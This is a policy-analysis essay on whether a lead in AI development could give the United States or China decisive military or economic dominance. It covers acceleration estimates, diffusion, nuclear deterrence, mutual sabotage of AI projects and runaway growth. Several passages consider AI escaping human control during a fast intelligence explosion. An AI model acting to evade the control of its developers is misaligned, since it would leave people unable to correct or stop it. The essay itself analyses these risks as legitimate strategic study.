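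The leader could instead use its lead to work on safety. With a three-month lead, it could pause development for three months and still be level with its rival. If AI also made safety research 10 times faster, those three months could produce as much safety work as 2.5 years at the ordinary pace. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration that AI could bring to training. If he is right, developers would have to slow down to stay safe, and a developer with a short lead could not slow down much before its rival caught up.

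### How followers catch up

In practice, a follower can learn from the leader, which the discussion so far has left out. Knowledge of how to build AI models spreads through publication, staff who change jobs, training on a rival's outputs, open-weight releases and theft. Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has argued in a debate with Davidson that this diffusion would hardly matter in a fast transition, because people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If rivals need three months to understand and reproduce an idea while the leader moves at 100 times the normal pace, the leader will have made 25 years' worth of normal progress by the time they have it working.

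AI developers are already publishing less. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to remove details that could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others a roadmap, which would increase the risks METR worries about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Safety can also be a reason to publish. OpenAI released a record of its progress in training even though the record helped competitors, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's own record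 (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But a rival can learn very little from such records about how a company made its progress.

Researchers who change employers take ideas with them. Kokotajlo expects this to stop almost completely once AI systems do the research, because hardly any human would know the important secrets and a rival cannot hire an AI away. But that would happen late in the process. People still run the research at Anthropic, and one person who remembers a crucial idea could save a follower months.

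Distillation, or training on the outputs of a rival's model, requires access to that model but no contact with anyone inside the rival company. The AI systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and the company finished training three of them between July and October 2026. If a leader delays each release by as long as its lead, the follower can only distill from a model no better than its own best. But long delays cost money, and a company that has to pay for ever more chips may need to sell its best model early. Distillation would then keep more of its value to followers in a fast transition than hiring would.

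Open-weight releases mostly give everyone access to followers' AI, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that trail the American leaders. Xi Jinping has publicly committed China to open source, but the panel in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* wondered whether the commitment would hold, and considered futures ranging from unrestricted release to full nationalisation. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines the Chinese company Zhipu publishing a model that can find unknown software flaws as well as Anthropic's Mythos can. In the story, security experts discover this ability only days later, after anyone could have downloaded the model. Governments will probably restrict such releases as models become more dangerous, but for now a follower has a commercial reason to continue them, since free models take customers from the leader.

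Theft helps a follower most at the beginning of the transition. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the model itself. Kokotajlo, one of those colleagues, argued in the debate with Davidson that theft would become much harder during an intelligence explosion, because the leader's AI would defend its networks and spies would have no human staff to recruit. These views are compatible if security is weak at the start and improves later. A thief with enough chips who copied the AI just as it became able to automate research could accelerate too, and the lead could shrink from months to weeks.

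Davidson objected more generally that if AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold between countries with similar AI, but he was imagining a follower that relied on people or on much weaker systems. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast explosion, a six-month lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster and much more cleverly. He accepted that copying might be too slow to close a gap of that size, but pointed out that the follower could get nearly equal AI once the explosion slowed down. Diffusion therefore helps a follower most when it is already close. A country with no advanced AI of its own would have to wait for the leader to sell it some, or for progress to level off.

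### Whether there is a race to win

In the 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argued that most new technologies have no finish line. No country changed the balance of power by getting electricity or cars first, and all developed countries now have both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not, with no slightly worse version in between. Alexander thought AI was usually more like the stealth bomber, since a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can steal or copy the rest.

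He made an exception for a "hard takeoff", in which AI reaches a threshold and then improves itself almost without limit. If China were six months ahead of the United States at that point, it might gain fusion power and starships overnight. But he argued that the makers would have no chance to correct one version before the next was vastly more powerful, so the AI would almost certainly not do what they wanted. He accused many advocates of a race of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises alignment and as a decisive one when someone proposes a delay. He accepted that if somebody worked out how to align AI, it would be good for them to get there before less careful developers.

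Alexander also doubted that the winner's identity would matter much even if AI stayed under control. He argued that rulers with almost unlimited wealth, whom nobody could overthrow, would have little reason to oppress anyone unless they were sadists, and he didn't think Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg was one. Some questions would remain contested, such as when people may have children, but he was content to leave those to any of the three systems. He did not think the choice between them was worth a lower chance of survival. His argument assumes that rulers oppress people mainly because they fear revolt or want their wealth. Some rulers have done it out of conviction, and abundance wouldn't remove that motive.

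His argument about races is strong for very slow transitions, where followers catch up and k is close to zero, and for very fast ones, where c, the chance that humans keep control, is close to zero. It is weaker for the speeds in between. At 10 times today's pace, a generation of models that now takes six months would take about 18 days. Developers could do a little testing in that time, and a three-month lead would equal 2.5 years of progress at today's pace. "Somewhat worse" AI can also be much worse at a particular task, as Kimi K3 was at cyberattacks. A national lead should therefore matter most in a transition that is too fast for followers to copy the leader but slow enough for people to stay in control.

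### How fast AI was progressing in late 2026

No AI company has reported progress at close to 10 times the old pace. The most detailed investigation found that the pace had doubled. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess was that AI's help with the research produced about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* A hiring spree or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

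Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. People often misjudge their own productivity, but one would expect a large gap between the employees' speed and the company's if experiments and computing power were bottlenecks. METR nevertheless saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because of the redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who said the report "is missing too much". It also reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while needing the company's cooperation.

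METR's estimate was enough to change the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent under even their most aggressive model. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

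Their simpler methods, which extend recent trends, predict the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A more elaborate model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, predicts it in February 2027. Most of these methods depend on data from Anthropic, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent and points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates dramatically.

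#### OpenAI's record

OpenAI's data cover pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text. The "loss" measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own computer code. OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of 37 per cent, and the later model gave it 47 per cent.

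Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70. The loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to that level at the old rate, and less than five months at the new one.

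This does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. As Kaplan points out, loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. The old rate was also unusually slow. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss.

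The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the sudden change happened because OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and then used spare computing power. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation to a smaller extent. A burst of progress like that ends when the accumulated ideas run out. But Pachocki reports that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models, and thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

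#### Evidence against a general acceleration

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader there, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The change may have been very recent, or the October measurements may have missed it. However, his remark came from an interview and is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

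In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks that forecasters rely too much on tests a computer can mark. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the real research tasks AI can reliably complete are much shorter than the forecasts imply. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. METR found a similar problem with coding tests. In an experiment listed in its *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. However, Naam uses little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because Anthropic has published less.

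Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speed-up in three of four measures, around the time models began reasoning at length before answering. The exception was a set of coding problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. AI may therefore be accelerating most at the kinds of work developers train it for, which now include AI research.

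#### Whether followers have accelerated too

If American developers doubled their pace in October 2025 and Chinese developers did not, a seven-month lag would have grown to nine and a half months a year later. The 80,000 Hours estimate of six and a half months suggests that Chinese companies have sped up too, perhaps partly by learning from American models. Ahmed warns that the gap could reach nine months, which is close to what one would expect if Chinese companies had not sped up. Neither Ahmed's figure nor the 80,000 Hours estimate counts unreleased models.

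## Whether a lead could give one state military control over the others

In a very fast transition, a lead of a few months could amount to decades of ordinary progress. Some people think such a gap would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, this idea became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release in 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. US policy then focused on slowing China's progress by restricting its supply of chips.

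The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could in principle allow one state to dominate all the others.
2. A lead of months over the nearest rival would be enough.
3. The leader could turn better software into military force before its rival caught up.
4. That force could overcome nuclear deterrence.
5. The leader's government would be willing to use it.

The argument also assumes that rivals would not wreck the project before it succeeded. A person can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five premises has a 70 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is 59 per cent. But k, the chance that a lead becomes lasting influence, could be higher than either figure, because a state can influence the world without dominating it.

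### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case that a lead could give one state military control over the others in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would do a century of military research in less than a decade. His main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

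He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the state that falls behind. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could cross the border unseen and sabotage land-based missiles. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of only a few months could be enough. Even before it had built a new army, the leading state might shut down its rival's forces by hacking, or threaten to kill every opposing official with small drones.

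Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to use their lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He rejects a treaty between equals because he thinks either side could break it and race to superintelligence before the other could respond.

The Gulf War supports his case less than it seems. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the coalition's technology was so devastating partly because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. The coalition had also spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. After it won, the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power.

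The comparison gives a rough idea of the speed the argument requires. If progress were 10 times as fast as today, the American lead of about seven months would equal about six years of progress at today's pace. For the lead to equal 20 to 30 years, progress would have to be about 35 to 50 times as fast as today, and military research would have to speed up as much as AI research.

### How far ahead the leader would have to be

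Few critics deny that AI could in principle make one state dominant. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), objects to assuming that AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. He argues that nobody could plan a defence against such an AI, and that racing to build it first would make little sense because people could not safely trust even their own government with it.

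In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) focus on the size of the gap between the leader and its rivals. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's AI, but the leader's main rival would have AI almost as good as the leader's. In their example, AI passes through a series of capability levels, and a state at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

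They also doubt that a leader could get many levels ahead. If returns to computing power and data diminish, extending the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Theft could also close the gap. They rate AI companies at two or three on a common five-point security scale, where five means being able to keep out the best-resourced states. Aschenbrenner also worries about weak security. He thinks that if China stole an automated AI researcher and took fewer precautions than the United States, it could reach superintelligence first. The country that leads at the start might therefore not end up dominant.

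The objection about levels is much weaker in a fast transition. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that China may be only months behind, but argue that a country whose AI did all its research could leap ahead in that time. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) considers such a leap unlikely, partly because many researchers who expect rapid progress had grown sceptical of a sudden takeoff. He wrote in June, before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A doubling is still far short of the 35-fold acceleration that would make a seven-month lead comparable to the one in the Gulf War.

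Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion would make it harder for anyone to keep control of AI. A state that cannot control the AI system meant to give it a decisive advantage does not have that advantage.

### From software to military force

A state can't use a new weapon design until it has built the weapon and its army has learned to fight with it. Fearon expects AI to have trouble speeding this up, because it takes thousands of small decisions on which people and organisations disagree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics is progressing comparatively slowly, which could prevent a leader from manufacturing enough drones in time. If a follower three months behind catches up after 15 months, as in the earlier example, the leader has little time to design, mass-produce and deploy a new class of weapon. The Manhattan Project took about three years, even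 with wartime money and priority.

The quickest gains would probably come from hacking and from better software for existing weapons, neither of which needs new factories. American models already far outperform the best Chinese open-weight models at cyberattacks. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal on the battlefield, at least in the short run, if it could disable its enemy's command systems while protecting its own. But the enemy would eventually repair its systems, so the attacker would have to destroy the enemy's weapons or overthrow its government before then.

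Fearon thinks that if both sides had similar AI, hacking might slightly reduce the risk of war. A general who suspects the enemy has hacked the army's networks has less reason to trust a complicated plan of attack. He also guesses that better sensors and targeting would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance.

### Nuclear deterrence

An article from LawAI argues that nuclear deterrence matters more than AGI. According to the article, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if deterrence remains intact. If AGI threatens deterrence, countries would take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back, which would endanger everyone no matter who wins.

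Fearon thinks deterrence would survive. To escape it, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed almost all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it in real conditions. The defender could also add decoys. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find the real weapons may be impossible even for an extremely powerful computer.

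Suppose a country has 200 hidden nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 200 only about 13 per cent of the time, and on average two survive. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 per cent raises the chance of complete success to 82 per cent. But the chances would not be independent. A sensor that could find one submarine could probably find the rest, so a single breakthrough might make complete success much more likely than in this calculation. The attacker would still risk losing its own cities if the method, which it had never used in war, failed.

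Missile defence has a similar problem, because the defender has to stop nearly everything. An opponent could add decoys or use hypersonic missiles, which change course unpredictably. It could also attack without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack coastal cities, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could even smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory.

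Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection nuclear weapons give. It has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very hard to invade, and American superiority has not forced it to give up its nuclear programme. He compares a contest between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about what is at stake.

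Many of these countermeasures take time, which is the main weakness of his argument if the transition is fast. Submarines are already at sea, but a country that began to rebuild its command network after its rival's AI took off might finish too late. Fearon also makes an exception for AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders, a possibility he considers fanciful. His argument is strong if AI makes familiar weapons much better, but nobody knows whether it would hold if a superintelligence had years of subjective research time and the rival had not yet noticed the danger.

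Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally committed to defending them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Brazil, Kenya and most others have none, and many also lack such an ally. The leading country could have overwhelming military power over them even if it could not threaten China or Russia.

### Whether the leader would act

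Even a state that could dominate its rivals might not try. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. A future president might find an AI-enabled strike more tempting if it seemed likely to disable a rival's weapons with few deaths. But Fearon thinks few leaders would see a planned first strike as worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

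Mateusz complains that advocates of a race rarely explain what the winner should do with its advantage. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is an exception. It proposes that a coalition of democracies should gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Mateusz doubts that even enormous superiority would let a country impose its values without unacceptable moral harm. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have only stone-age technology, yet they have violently resisted every attempt at contact.

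That example illustrates willingness more than power, since India could easily conquer the island but chooses to leave its people alone. It does show that the advantage a leader needs depends on its aims. A leader might be able to stop a rival's AI programme just by destroying some data centres and preventing their replacement. Making more than a billion people live under institutions they reject would require far more power and far more willingness to use it.

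### Whether rivals would attack first

A rival might not wait to see how the leader behaved. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that fear of a rival's superintelligence will lead states into a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is supposed to work as follows:

- A state learns that a rival is about to hand over its AI research to AI. It expects the rival to become unbeatable, and no promise of good behaviour can reassure it.
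- The state is able to disrupt the project. Frontier AI requires data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, and most AI companies have poor security.
- It begins with spying and covert sabotage. If those fail, it moves on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres or power stations.
- Both sides know that the other can do this, so neither makes an all-out bid for superintelligence.

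The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state instead attacks a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. To make the standoff more stable, they want governments to tell each other which projects they would sabotage, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Their clearest red line is a large number of AIs designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement.

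Critics doubt that such a standoff would hold. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI research is automated gradually. A state may not know when to act, or whether an attack would do more than delay the project. Its threats may also not be credible. In 2018 the United States indicated that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

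David Abecassis objects that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the project and that the state would have to spend heavily to protect it.

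Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports the critics on red lines. Its pace of progress doubled while people were still running the research, so it never clearly crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. METR's public assessment came roughly a year after the speed-up began. Foreign intelligence services may have known sooner, but they would still have had to decide how much automation was too much.

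Even a successful standoff would probably be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without huge data centres, which would leave fewer obvious targets. They still think deterrence deserves study, because the extra time could help with alignment and diplomacy. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development, looks for changes that would let the scheme meet the conditions for deterrence.

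Sabotage therefore cannot be relied on to prevent a decisive advantage, but the argument behind MAIM is still a problem for advocates of a race. The more convincing their case that the winner will dominate, the more reason a state that is falling behind has to attack before anyone wins.

#### What rival leaders believe

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that the risk of such an attack depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to escape nuclear deterrence may attack. But Mueller also suggests that China might happily let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could and then put the technology to better use. Chinese leaders may even doubt that Washington could control AGI built by an American company, which would give them less reason to fear an American lead.

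The other contributors disagree about whether speed makes war more likely. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks competition pushes developers to neglect safety and security and makes international crises likely. Sarah Kreps sees more danger in a long period when no government knows how advanced its rivals are. She thinks rapid progress could be stabilising if governments could observe it, and that AGI could help them predict how a crisis might escalate. She assumes governments can follow one another's progress through sources such as published tests. That assumption looks weaker now that Anthropic withholds the most informative evidence about its automated research.

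Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the kind of inspections Hendrycks and Khoja want would be difficult. Military and civilian AI often look the same, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members would make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. That could reduce fear of surprise weapons, but it would help little against a civilian laboratory whose AI was rapidly improving itself.

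### A race without a single winner

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl rejects the idea of one race with one winner. He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the best models and in compute while China leads in spreading cheaper AI around the world and building it into machines and factories. Kahl thought this had become more likely in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip, the company's second most powerful, to approved Chinese customers. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND count at least five separate races, including those to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to shape the technology other countries use.

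The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, likewise says he is sceptical of the decisive strategic advantage but not of AI. He thinks the United States also needs more electricity and manufacturing and wider use of AI, and that without these China might do better once computing power stops being the main constraint.

Kahl's view depends on a lead in one field not carrying over into the others. Such leads don't carry over today, but superintelligence might be able to design better robots, factories and chips, and a large lead in models could then spread to those fields. Whether it spread in time would depend on existing industry. If factory capacity is the main limit on turning designs into an army, China has much of the capacity the United States would need most, which makes it harder for the United States to turn a lead in models into military control.

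### What would have to be true

For the United States to gain military control over China, AI would probably have to advance tens of times faster than today, and China would have to fail to steal the crucial systems. The United States would then have about a year to act, so it would have to rely mainly on hacking, existing weapons and whatever its factories could produce in that time. It would need a way to find and disable nearly all of China's nuclear weapons, and a president who trusted that method enough to risk American cities. People would also have to keep control of the AI throughout. If China led instead, it would face the same conditions, and American submarines would be an especially hard target.

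Nobody can rule out a decisive advantage, because a superintelligence that could meet one of the technical conditions would be more likely to meet the others. But a seven-month lead, with AI progressing at twice its old pace, falls far short of that. A decisive advantage becomes plausible only if the acceleration continues much further, and even then it is far from certain.

Even a smaller advantage could let a country negotiate better terms on trade, territory and the rules for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which the leader has overwhelming superiority at every level of conflict below nuclear war. Mateusz imagines an America that could win a war against China and its partners, though with sizeable losses, or one that has the best bargaining position in the world but still has to compromise.

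A war over Taiwan could be an early test of such a lead. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion, especially if China had the technology first. An American lead could instead help Taiwan's defenders destroy an invasion fleet. Neither side would need to defeat the other's nuclear deterrent to do this, but both would be fighting under the threat of nuclear escalation.

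A partial advantage could also make nuclear war more likely. If AI improved the leader's chance of destroying most of a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival might build more, hide them in riskier places or prepare to launch at the first warning. Countries without nuclear weapons would have even more reason to worry, and some might build their own.

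## Whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate the world without attacking anyone if its economy grew so much faster than the others that theirs became negligible by comparison. Forethought researcher Tom Davidson explored this route to a decisive strategic advantage in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would go to war to stop the leader.

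Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that even a huge economy would not let a country dictate to nuclear powers. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would also have far better technology, which would probably let it overcome nuclear deterrence at some point.

### Why accelerating growth would widen the gap

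In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year. If two countries both grow at 3 per cent, their relative sizes stay the same. For example, economies of size 30 and 20 would reach about 73 and 49 after 30 years, and the first would still be 1.5 times as large.

Davidson thinks growth could become faster than exponential once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. Today a country that gets richer can buy more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. With such AI it could turn output into labour, which would produce more output and then more labour. The growth rate would rise as the economy grew. He illustrates this with a formula:

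Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

Y<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its output. Suppose k is 0.001 and the two economies again start at 30 and 20, so they initially grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year. After 30 years the larger economy's output is 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 and the smaller one's is 20 / (1 − 0.6) = 50.

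| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end, because by year 30 the larger economy is growing at 30 per cent a year and the smaller one at 5 per cent. After 33 years and four months, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe a period before technology reaches its limits.

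The smaller economy follows the same path about 17 years behind. That delay makes little difference to their relative size while economies take decades to double, but a large difference once they double every year or two. Davidson gives a similar example in which the leader starts 50 per cent larger, which puts it 14 years ahead at 3 per cent growth. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is about 128 times as large.

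### Trade and the need for half the world's output

The formula leaves out trade between countries. When countries trade, the growth of one helps the others, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If it did not trade while all the other countries traded with each other, they would form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

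Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly let the United States outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 per cent to 8 per cent. Davidson applies that multiple to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying America's 25 per cent share by eight would give 200 per cent. The ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70 per cent of world output. The same calculation takes China from 20 per cent to two-thirds.

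Applying the factor to the ratio is reasonable, because Britain's ratio to the rest of the world also rose about eightfold. The dates are a bigger problem, because Davidson places the rise in the Industrial Revolution, but much of it came before there were factories. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated, very roughly, that Britain had about 3 per cent of world output in 1700, 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870. A rise like Britain's from 1700 to 1870 would take the United States to just over half of world output, but one like Britain's from 1820 to 1870 would take it only to about 38 per cent.

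A group of allies could also pass the threshold together. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, so the group would fall below half if it lost any one member. Adjusting for price differences, which may better reflect how much each country can physically build, already puts the group well under half.

A bloc with a bare majority would also take a long time to become dominant. In Davidson's formula, a bloc that starts with 50.5 per cent becomes six times as large as the rest only after its economy has grown about 250-fold. The leader in the table needed only tenfold growth to reach the same ratio. Technology might reach its limits before the bloc's small advantage had compounded that far.

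### Foreign supply chains

No country makes everything it needs to keep growing. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of those chips.

Davidson accepts that suddenly breaking off trade would cause large economic losses, but thinks a leader might do it anyway. Suppose the break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the United States had more than half of world output before, it would still have more than half afterwards. If its economy doubled every year, or eventually every few weeks, it would soon recover the lost output. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

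This reply works only if the leader loses no larger a share of its output than the others do. If the United States started with 60 per cent of world output and lost two-thirds of its own while the rest of the world lost one-third, its share would fall to 43 per cent. Other countries could instead lose more if they had come to depend on American AI for most of their research and management. The outcome would depend largely on whether the United States could replace foreign machinery before the others could replace American AI, perhaps with Chinese models.

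### Diffusion through trade

Davidson is least sure of his answer to the third objection, that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century because they could adopt technologies that already existed. Followers can steal or imitate AI models, and they can also copy physical products, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart.

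Davidson expects a lot of diffusion even if nobody steals anything. American companies would have abundant AI labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. An American AI might therefore teach workers in a German factory to build better robots with the machines they already have, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners might keep most of the gains. A company with no competitors could charge much more.

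The companies that make these deals have little reason to consider how the deals affect America's share of the world economy. A sale to Germany enriches both the buyer and the seller, but it also teaches other German companies how the technology works. The US government could stop that only by banning sales that would make the US richer. Davidson thinks this would take a very large effort, and that many Americans would object to making themselves and fellow democracies poorer for the sake of dominance.

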